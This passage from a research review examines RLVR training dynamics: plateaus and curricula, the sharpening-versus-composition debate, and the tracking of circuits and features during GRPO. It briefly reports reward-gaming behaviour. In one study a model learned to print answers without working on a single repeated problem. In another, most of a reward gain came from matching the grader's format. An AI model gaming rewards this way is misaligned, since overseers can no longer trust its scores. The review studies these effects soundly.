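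### Why solved problems still help

During a plateau in the mixture, the useful updates come from problems that the model has already mastered. Even at 99 percent reward, a short problem still has a small gradient, proportional to 1 − D. Each update makes q a little larger, which hardly affects the short problems but increases the attention that the right turn receives in long ones.

To bring the next length within reach, q has to rise by only about ln(R), which is 1.1 for a ratio of 3 and 1.9 for a ratio of 7. But the training signal from the short problems fades as the model nears perfect accuracy on them. With wide gaps between lengths, the signal falls to around d^(−(C_B − 1)) before the next length contributes anything, so the plateau lasts a long time. With narrow gaps, the next length begins to contribute while the model is still making some mistakes on the previous one. Huang and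 colleagues call this a relay.

With GRPO, a model learns from solved problems only through its rare failures on them. If it solves a problem 99.9 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain a wrong answer, and the other groups contribute nothing. Removing solved problems from the training data can save compute, but it would also remove this source of progress. If the theory carries over to real runs, removing them during a plateau could make the plateau last longer.

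The theorems use the average gradient over all possible rollouts, but a real run estimates it from a batch, and the resulting sampling noise is another obstacle. In the simplified model of *h1* (2025), training directly on problems with horizon H requires a batch size that grows exponentially with H to get a fixed fraction of the noise-free improvement, and that improvement also shrinks exponentially. If training instead increases the horizon one step at a time, the total number of samples grows only polynomially, under a mild condition on the gradients. A real run could therefore stay on a plateau that would eventually end if the gradient were exact.

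### Experiments with narrow and wide gaps

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network like the one in their proofs, using 96 states and batches of 512 problems. They trained the one-step skill separately, froze it, and then trained the attention with REINFORCE. Reward became nearly perfect when all the problems had length 5, but stayed almost flat in separate runs at lengths 15 and 45.

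They also measured how often the model's strongest attention was on the right turn. This measure gives credit for individual steps, so it can detect progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses. At the longer lengths it was nearly flat too, which means all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for these plateaus.

One mixed run used problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, each three times the previous length. The other used lengths 5 and 35, a ratio of 7. In the first run, reward rose at each length soon after it rose at the previous one. In the second, reward at length 35 stayed near zero throughout training, even though half of the problems had that length, compared with only a third at length 45 in the first run.

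This test departs from the theory in that its 96 states form a cycle, so the model can reach the right answer by applying the changes in any order. Huang and colleagues consider the effect mild at these lengths. If the model picked one of the listed changes at random at each step, it would use all of them exactly once about 3.8 percent of the time at length 5, but about three times in a million at length 15. The shortcut may have made the shortest problems easier to start on, but it can't have helped much with the longer ones.

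In the other experiments, Huang and colleagues trained language models to multiply two N-digit numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct product and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 1,000 GRPO updates, with eight rollouts per problem. Every 25 updates, they tested the model on 200 new problems of each size.

In the first experiments, each model trained on numbers of one length at a time. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 updates on three-digit and four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 updates. Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger and newer model, learned four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and some of its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. The point at which learning stalls therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

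The mixed runs compared these sets of sizes:

| Model | Narrow gaps | Wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 digits | 3, 6, 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 digits | 4, 10, 18 digits |

When the gaps between sizes were narrow, accuracy on each size began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the size below had improved substantially, and the hardest size reached nontrivial accuracy. When the gaps were wide, accuracy on the next size up plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest size stayed at zero throughout.

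The wide-gap runs are therefore better evidence for the plateau than for the jump. Huang and colleagues describe delayed jumps at some of the harder sizes, but at the hardest size they observed no take-off in either the small network or the language models. A flat line over 1,000 updates is consistent with the long wait the theory predicts, but it is equally consistent with a run that would never have learned.

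The comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is easier to interpret, since nine digits was the hardest size in both mixtures. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the hardest size was also much harder in absolute terms. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers involves 100 single-digit products, and two eighteen-digit numbers involve 324. The model also had to fit its answer into 8,192 tokens, a limit that may have mattered more for the larger numbers.

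### Gaps in other tasks

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a different task. The model receives a starting point and the links of two chains in scrambled order, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If enough training problems start near the end, reinforcement learning on the final answer teaches a one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, and the skill extends to problems that start farther from the end. If the share of problems that start near the end approaches zero, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

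A guess between the two ends is right about half the time, so this model can be stuck at a reward well above zero. As in the flat region of the multi-turn task, successes help the model learn only if they tend to come from correct steps.

The graph experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier problems must also call for the same skill as the hard ones, so length alone can't measure the gap between two sets of problems. The model's written reasoning showed why two of the easier types of graph didn't help. After practice on two-armed graphs, it often explored only two branches before answering. When the easier graphs had very short arms, it solved them by lookup and showed no sign of backtracking on the harder ones. Neither shortcut reliably solves the five-armed graphs that did help.

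Very hard problems take up compute and provide little signal, so narrow gaps don't justify filling the training set with them. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, which also contained hard ones.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained on grade-school mathematics problems and regularly re-estimated how hard each one was for the current model. Test accuracy was 64.5 percent when training stayed with problems of medium difficulty, 65.9 percent when it moved on to somewhat harder ones, and 64.1 percent when it moved on to even harder ones. These are averages over three seeds, and the differences are small. The runs had no near-zero plateau, so they support the general point about spacing but don't test the theory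 of plateaus.

### Where the theory may not apply

In the theory, problems differ only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, hard problems may require rare skills that easy problems never exercise, and that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search. If the model lacks one of those skills altogether, more practice on easy problems won't teach it, however narrow the gaps are.

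The assumption that wrong steps almost never lead to a right answer is also strong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case where it fails. At each step, the model chooses between two subtasks. A model that always chooses the correct one earns the reward every time, but a model that always chooses the other still earns it half the time. Whether training succeeds then depends on how likely the model was to choose correctly at the start. If that probability is too low, reinforcement learning can strengthen the wrong choice, and further training makes the problem worse.

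Finally, the theory assumes that the model already has the basic skill and only needs to learn to apply it in sequence. The theorems show that this is enough to produce a plateau and a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model. On the HAS puzzles, for instance, Qwen3-4B-Instruct also had to learn the correct syntax for a basic instruction. In this theory, that knowledge would already have been in the frozen network.

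## Does the gain come from learning to combine skills?

A model that leaves a near-zero plateau solves problems it almost never solved before. It may have learned to combine skills it already had, such as two operations it could previously perform only separately. Or it may already have produced the whole solution on its own, though rarely, and training only made that solution more likely, which is called sharpening. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether RLVR does more than sharpen.

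### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

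The argument rests on pass@k at large k. If a base model finds a correct answer within 128 or 1,024 attempts, it could already solve the problem, and training at most made correct answers more frequent. A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's.

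In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, one model they tested, from the prolonged-training project ProRL, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96 percent of the time, against 12 percent for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

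### What pass@k can settle

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle produce any finite answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can therefore be "new" only relative to a stated number of attempts. Training involves far more attempts than most tests, so it can reinforce successes that are too rare for a test to detect.

The shape of the pass@k curves can mislead too. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.05% to 1%. The gap in pass@k between the base and trained models is about 1 point at one attempt, 66 points at 128 attempts, and less than 1 point at 10,000. A gap that widens as k grows therefore shows that the base model rarely solves the problem, but doesn't prove that it is unable to.

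The choice of problems also matters. In a run that Yue and colleagues tracked, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. A model that already succeeds on a quarter of its attempts can earn much more reward just by repeating what works, so such runs provide little evidence about problems that it almost never solves.

### Nesting functions the model already knew

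Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and tested problems that were hard for the starting model. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by collapsing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught these functions to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model makes many attempts and is then trained only on those with correct answers.

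During reinforcement learning, prompts contained the functions' names but not their definitions, and the model earned reward for giving the correct output string. The training and test problems used different sets of functions, so the model had never practised the tested combinations.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model's accuracy was about 90 percent on one function but stayed below 25 percent on two nested functions and close to zero on three or more. Reinforcement learning on two nested functions instead raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on three and from 1 to 15 percent on four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached only 15 percent on two functions and never exceeded 2.6 percent on three.

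Errors in applying individual functions can't account for this difference. If the model applied each function correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy would be 81 percent on pairs and 73 percent on triples. The strings passed from one function to the next may be harder than ordinary test strings, but over half of the model's failures on triples came from ignoring the nesting altogether. After training on pairs, the model no longer made that mistake, and most of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

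Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent in a model that already knew the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

### Shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Llama may already have learned something about nesting in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only have brought this out. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection to the string experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data.

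The task is to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. If a rule links b with dff, an expansion turns b into dff, and a contraction turns dff back into b. The model was pretrained on long chains of these single steps in both directions. In reinforcement learning, it started from an expanded string and had to contract it to the single letter the string had grown from.

An answer could contain at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that took one step at a time didn't fit, so the model needed shortcuts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, but the researchers could check every step afterwards. They counted two kinds of valid shortcut:

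- A macro contraction does several dependent steps at once. For example, it turns bae directly into a, where the rules would first turn ae into c and then bc into a.
- A parallel contraction does independent steps at once, such as turning dffae into bc.

At first, training mainly strengthened single contractions. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. The model found new macros throughout training, but by the end most of those it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

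The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning taught it a new procedure, because pretraining had contained only single steps.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. An answer with an invalid step can still end in the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then imitates the whole answer, including the bad step. GRPO also learns from the failures. If n of the G attempts in a group succeed, the direction in which GRPO pushes a feature, such as a particular shortcut, depends on the sign of

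k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures contain the feature. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut occurs in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning makes it more likely, because it sees only the successes.

The formula leaves out some parts of GRPO, such as its limit on the size of updates. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would change the model in the same direction. The difference comes from training repeatedly on small samples.

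Shortcuts developed reliably only when pretraining had included many contractions in a row. A control model that saw about as many contractions in total, but fewer in a row, did much worse. The model therefore needed experience of carrying out steps in sequence as well as knowledge of each step.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. The researchers replaced the names of the logic gates with arbitrary tokens and used supervised examples to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. They then tested it on four levels of difficulty, none of which could be solved by removing one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at these levels within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

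All of these solutions used a valid macro. One macro reduces X XOR (Y XOR Y) to X, because Y XOR Y is always false. The model also learned to reduce X OR (Y XOR Y) to X, which training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. It did not reduce (X AND Y) OR X to X, a simplification with a different structure, on any of the 11 circuits where this would have worked. The new skill therefore extended to similar cases but not to simplifying logic in general. These identities may also have been in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so the small grammar model provides clearer evidence.

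### New patterns in Countdown

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and sorted the answers by pattern. For instance, 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed A/B + C and all the four-number patterns that extend it, such as A/B + C + D, from the training puzzles. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to produce the missing patterns, first the three-number one and then the four-number ones.

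A model that builds larger patterns from smaller ones should produce this order. But the order alone is weak evidence of this, because shorter expressions may just be easier to find.

Park and colleagues also found that the base model could already write expressions with all the missing patterns. But even with 512 times the training budget, it very rarely used them on puzzles that required them. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

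Some combinations were much harder than others of the same length, so a model that learns one kind may still fail at another. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88 percent of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61 percent of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. In the second case, the model has to write the division sign before the divisor. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise treats longer chains, switching between skills, and dependence on distant steps as separate obstacles.

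### When reinforcement learning adds little

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that the gain comes from learning to combine skills. In its task, the model is given three pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output. The programming language has 119 basic operations, and a program's depth is the number of levels of nested operations. Qwen3-8B couldn't do the task at all before fine-tuning.

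Some depth-2 programs can be replaced by a single operation. Ma and Anand filtered these out because a model could solve them with that one operation and appear to have combined several.

After fine-tuning on 450 examples of single operations, the model solved none of 500 depth-2 problems, even with 512 attempts at each. After GRPO training from this starting point, depth-2 pass@64 was still 1 percent or less.

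That result is weaker than it sounds, because three of the four runs had other faults. One used too low a learning rate, another wiped out the model's skill at single operations, and a third penalized drift from the starting model so strongly that reward fell. In the fourth, with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on single operations rose from 38.7 to 50.5 percent, but all the apparent gains at depth 2 came from problems that a simpler program could solve.

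The runs that started with some ability to combine skills are more informative. When fine-tuning also included 100 depth-2 examples, depth-2 pass@64 was 20.4 percent before GRPO. GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but the advantage was gone by 512 attempts, as expected from sharpening. Using 250 depth-2 examples instead raised the starting pass@64 to 35.2 percent, a far larger gain than GRPO had produced, and GRPO then made no detectable difference.

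When the model could earn partial credit for a correct part of a program, the share of attempts that earned it rose from 18 to 36 percent, but there was no statistically detectable increase in the number of problems the model solved.

Ma and Anand also ran GRPO on depth-3 problems alone, starting from the model with 100 depth-2 examples. At most one attempt in each batch of 2,048 succeeded, and depth-3 pass@64 rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent after 150 steps. If each step used one batch, the run made about 307,000 attempts, nearly as many as DELTA's model made on HAS before its take-off. Ma and Anand accept that longer training might have succeeded, so it is unknown whether the plateau would have ended.

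### More reliable steps without new combinations

A model can also start solving long problems without learning anything new about combining steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rule for combining two elements. In one, each element is three letters, and the rule adds two elements position by position, so that A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. Reinforcement learning used only problems with one operation, while the tests used problems with two to five.

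Before training, the models failed some test problems on all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Under the per-step arithmetic described earlier, higher accuracy on individual steps can explain most of this gain.

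Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the result a new capability, because the models now solve problems that were practically out of reach. The result could also be called sharpening, if that means making existing behaviour more reliable, so the dispute is partly about definitions. The experiment also shows that pass@k can rise from zero to a high level without any training on combinations, so such a rise is not enough to show that a model has learned to combine skills.

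### Few of these runs had a near-zero plateau

| Study | What the model could do before reinforcement learning | Near-zero plateau during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solve 26 percent of the training problems per attempt, in the run followed over time | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Solve most of the test questions, given enough attempts | Not reported; mainly compares models before and after training |
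| Yuan and colleagues | Apply single functions, and sometimes pairs | No |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Carry out single steps, often several in a row | Not reported; 60 percent of the grammar problems needed no shortcut |
| Park and colleagues | Write all the patterns, but rarely for the right puzzle | Not reported |
| Ma and Anand | Use single operations, and in some runs solve some depth-2 problems | Yes, on depth-3 problems, with no take-off in 150 steps |
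| Wang and colleagues | Solve some problems with one operation | Reward started near zero but rose within 100 steps |

None of these studies reports a long near-zero plateau followed by a take-off. The most similar curve is the reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which rose sharply from near zero. But each training problem in that experiment had only one operation, so the rise could not have come from learning to combine operations.

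In the grammar experiment, success on the hardest problems came only after thousands of iterations. Easier problems provided reward in the meantime, as in the mixtures that Huang and colleagues studied. The final stage of DELTA's HAS run had no easier family to provide reward. DELTA's model solved new combinations of bouncing-ball problems, but Sun and colleagues tested this after the jump, so the result can't show whether learning to combine skills caused the jump.

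### Why the results differ

One difference is whether the model trains on problems that require combining skills and that it sometimes solves. Yuan and colleagues saw large gains only when training included pairs of skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar contrast on unseen combinations. Reinforcement learning on compound problems raised the score 37.8 points above fine-tuning alone, while reinforcement learning on single operations raised it 10.0 points.

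Ma and Anand's single-operation model never solved a genuine depth-2 problem, so it had no success to reinforce. A lack of successes can't explain the small gains of their other models, which started out solving at least a fifth of the depth-2 problems within 64 attempts.

The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. In the string experiment, the prompt names the functions and gives their order, so the model only has to carry them out. In the grid task, the model has to work out from three examples which of the 119 operations to use and how to nest them. Practice at carrying out functions in a given order may not help with that.

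The grid models also wrote the program without reasoning first. Ma and Anand added written reasoning to the fine-tuning examples, and GRPO then added up to 3.8 points. But this model often misread the grids or wrote a program that didn't match its reasoning, and it still did worse than the one that answered directly. Better reasoning might give a different result.

Prior knowledge limits which methods reinforcement learning can select. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, where some problems are easier to solve forwards and others backwards. When the model had learned both methods, reinforcement learning taught it which to use, and accuracy on longer problems reached at least 95 percent. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent and didn't develop the other.

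*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found similar evidence in agents that work in a computer's command line. It tracked 60 low-level skills, and those that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare. The skills the agent used on a given task changed much more. This suggests that training mainly reorganised existing skills, which could produce new combinations without adding new basic skills.

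The results of Yuan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, since both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on single steps was enough for longer problems in Wang and colleagues' experiment but not in Yuan and colleagues'. This may be because Wang and colleagues started from the released model, while Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on single functions, after which it often ignored nesting. If that fine-tuning weakened an existing ability to work through several steps, some of the later gain was recovery rather than a new skill. Testing the released model on nested functions, with their definitions in the prompt, would help distinguish the two.

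## Have new circuits been seen forming during a plateau?

A circuit is a small set of network components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Researchers have watched circuits form during plateaus in supervised training, but none appear to have tracked a circuit through a plateau of near-zero reward during reinforcement learning of a pretrained language model. The closest studies either compare finished models or track runs in which the model already earned reward at the start.

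### What would count as evidence

Many circuits consist largely of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. To show that a circuit formed during a plateau, researchers would have to track the same components across checkpoints, find that they developed while reward was still flat, and show that the later gain in reward depends on them. They usually test this dependence by ablation, switching the components off (for instance, by setting their output to zero) and checking whether the model still solves the problems.

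Ablating a circuit in a finished model shows that the model needs it by then. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, it doesn't show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires intervening during training. The survey's example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", it finds the earlier "A B" and predicts C. These heads form during a short period of training, when the model also gets sharply better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier.

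Tracking the same components through training can also be difficult. The heads that carry out an algorithm sometimes change while the algorithm stays the same. In other cases, many heads each change gradually and only their combined effect changes sharply, so a search for one head that appears suddenly would find nothing.

### Circuits that formed during supervised plateaus

The best-known precedent is a 2023 study of grokking by Nanda and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They found that a network trained on modular addition computed its answers using trigonometric identities. Earlier checkpoints showed that this circuit had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped when the general circuit took over from the memorised answers, and training then removed the components that had stored them.

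Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a closer parallel to the near-zero plateau, where there are no memorised answers. They trained small transformers on new examples at every step, so the networks couldn't memorise and the training loss itself stayed flat. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each number and the one before it, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number.

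During the plateau, the network learned to copy that first number but mostly repeated a single token for the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of its outputs were the same as the output that followed. Its internal states at different positions also became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The output layer therefore received almost the same input at every position.

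Meanwhile, the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss had barely moved. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied this attention by ten during training, the plateau became shorter. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. When they supplied the attention and embedding weights from a finished run and trained only the remaining layers, there was no significant plateau. Supplying the finished feed-forward layer instead made little difference.

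This evidence meets most of the standard. One measurable part of the network grew while performance was flat, and changing it changed the length of the plateau. The main experiments used a one-layer network with one attention head, but repetition and near-parallel states also appeared early in the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

Two other studies in the survey found that language models developed internal structure before the related ability improved. In one, attention patterns that follow grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in learning those facts.

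These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Supervised training gives the correct token at every position, so the gradient contains information about the solution even when the loss is barely falling. In GRPO, a batch in which every rollout earns zero provides no reward signal to strengthen any circuit. Hidden progress would have to come from occasional successes, partial credit or easier problems in the batch. In the one-layer theory of *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, for example, practice on short problems strengthens attention to the right turn while reward on longer ones is still flat.

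### Extra components for combining proof rules

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence linking reinforcement learning to circuits for combining skills. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next command in short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of each, and five need several rules. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and then combine the proofs of p and q.

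Sheng and Fu forced 25 to 90 percent of the weights to be zero in some models to make the circuits smaller and easier to inspect. They ran GRPO only on multi-rule proofs, starting from checkpoints that had supervised training on single-rule tasks, multi-rule tasks, or a full curriculum.

They then searched each model for a compact circuit, a small set of components that still produced the right command with the other candidates ablated. Bridge components are those in a multi-rule circuit that don't appear in the circuits for its individual rules, and their share of the multi-rule circuit is the bridge fraction. If a multi-rule circuit has 100 components and 66 also appear in the single-rule circuits, its bridge fraction is 0.34.

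The runs that started from the full curriculum gained most from reinforcement learning and had the largest bridge fractions. There were two versions of the curriculum, which differed in how much the wording and layout of the proofs varied:

| Variation in wording and layout | Multi-rule accuracy before GRPO | After GRPO | Bridge fraction after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 43.8% | 68.5% | 0.343 |
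| Extensive | 46.7% | 78.0% | 0.161 |

In the other runs, the average bridge fraction (the share of extra components) was at most 0.054. Sheng and Fu treat the link as directional rather than as a measured effect, because it rests on only these two conditions. The condition with the larger gain had the smaller bridge fraction.

Ablation provides stronger evidence that the bridge components matter. In a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero, accuracy on the five multi-rule tasks was between 97.5 and 100 percent. Removing all the bridge components lowered it to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. When Sheng and Fu compared bridge components with other components of the same type, in the same layer and with similar importance scores, the results varied by task. As a group, the bridge components help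 the model combine rules, but they aren't always more specific to that job than the rest of the circuit.

Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from finished models rather than tracking them during GRPO, so it is unclear when the components formed. The curriculum models already solved over 40 percent of the multi-rule proofs before reinforcement learning, so some of the bridge components may have formed during supervised training. These runs also didn't start from a near-zero plateau.

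### When two circuits only seem to match

Sheng and Fu mainly argue that claims about circuits depend on how researchers extract and compare them. In one test, they listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in a model with no forced zeros and in one with 75 percent zeros. The lists had an average overlap of 0.67 (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists), equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads.

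However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in a fixed order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When it broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head out of ten. Breaking ties in a fixed order could also make a circuit look stable across checkpoints when it is not.

High agreement between repeated measurements can be uninformative. Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same checkpoint and found that groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so most of the agreement came from selecting a large share of the connections.

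### Attention heads that come and go during GRPO

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked circuits during GRPO. Using competition problems, they extracted a circuit every 100 steps from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics. During supervised fine-tuning, new attention heads joined the circuit and mostly stayed. During GRPO, heads joined and dropped out, and the number of new heads rose and fell with reward. Park, Jeong and Kang interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and keeps the useful ones.

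Their method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, though, so a head that was already active can seem to emerge when it crosses the cutoff. One of their experiments gives some evidence of this. They took heads that had joined the circuit after 100 steps of training on grade-school problems and halved the output of the same heads in the original model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. If that drop is real, the heads were already contributing before GRPO began. But the drop is only three problems, and accuracy on two other sets of problems improved.

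Before GRPO, the model already solved 56 percent of problems on MATH, a standard benchmark, so it started well above zero. The result from Llama-3.2-1B, which was weaker at mathematics, may be more relevant. In that model, GRPO activated many more attention heads after step 500, across the early and middle layers. Park, Jeong and Kang suggest that a weaker model has to develop broader skills instead of refining a compact circuit, but they describe this as a correlation.

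### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Other researchers have tracked features instead of circuits. Features are patterns in a model's internal activity. At each token and layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, and any one number may help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each state using only a few of them. In one study below, the state has 1,536 numbers and the dictionary has 12,288 directions, of which 32 are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active.

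A sparse autoencoder measures how strongly a given pattern is present, but it doesn't show which components produced the pattern or whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to remove or add the pattern and see how the output changes.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the clearest claim that reinforcement learning creates new features. It tracks 13 features over 29 checkpoints of a mathematics run, and their scores rose steadily from near zero in the first few checkpoints. One feature is most active where the model presents its final answer, and another on the phrase "we can write" before a new equation. The paper concludes that RLVR built these behaviours from scratch.

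There are two reasons for doubt. First, the dictionary came from the final model alone, so if the same feature had pointed in a slightly different direction earlier, it would have registered weakly or not at all. Second, the score is roughly the feature's share of activity on words associated with reasoning minus its share on other words, so a feature equally prominent on both would score close to zero however active it was. Showing that the 13 features matter for correct answers would require ablating them.

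The same study also trained the model on single hard problems that it had failed on all eight attempts. In four of the ten runs, reward on the problem rose from 0.00 to at least 0.98. Accuracy on a wider mathematics test then rose in two of those runs and fell in the other two. In one run, the model learned to print the answer without any working. Its average response shrank from 511 to 46 tokens, and its accuracy on the wider test fell from 65 to 48 percent.

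A rise from zero to near-perfect reward can therefore come from a shortcut rather than a circuit that solves the problem. The risk is greater with a single repeated problem, where the model can memorize the answer, than with a family of puzzles such as HAS, where each puzzle needs its own program.

### Most of the amplified features concerned formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with the dictionary by training it on the original model and all later checkpoints together, so that a feature corresponds to the same direction throughout the run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved it every 50 steps up to step 600.

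About 86 percent of the total increase in feature activity happened before step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, so the data can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual within that interval. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off formulas. Features tied to the content of the problem, such as objects and units, became weaker.

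The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, and accuracy by that standard rose from 5 to 17.5 percent. When Du and colleagues counted correct answers with or without the wrapper, accuracy rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Most of the measured gain therefore came from putting answers in the format the grader accepted.

To test whether the amplified features were responsible for the gain, the researchers added the same directions to the original model's internal state, a method called steering. According to the abstract, this recovered about 80 percent of the gain. In the detailed results, steering at the best strength raised accuracy with the wrapper to 19.2 percent, slightly above the trained model's accuracy, although the difference is well within the margin of error. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect. So the original model could already do most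 of what training had brought out.

Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But steering the original model by activating the arithmetic features recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept these features active as it worked through a problem, whereas in the original model they faded. Training may therefore have changed how the model sustains a calculation, which would fit the modest improvement in reasoning when a resumed run trained for longer.

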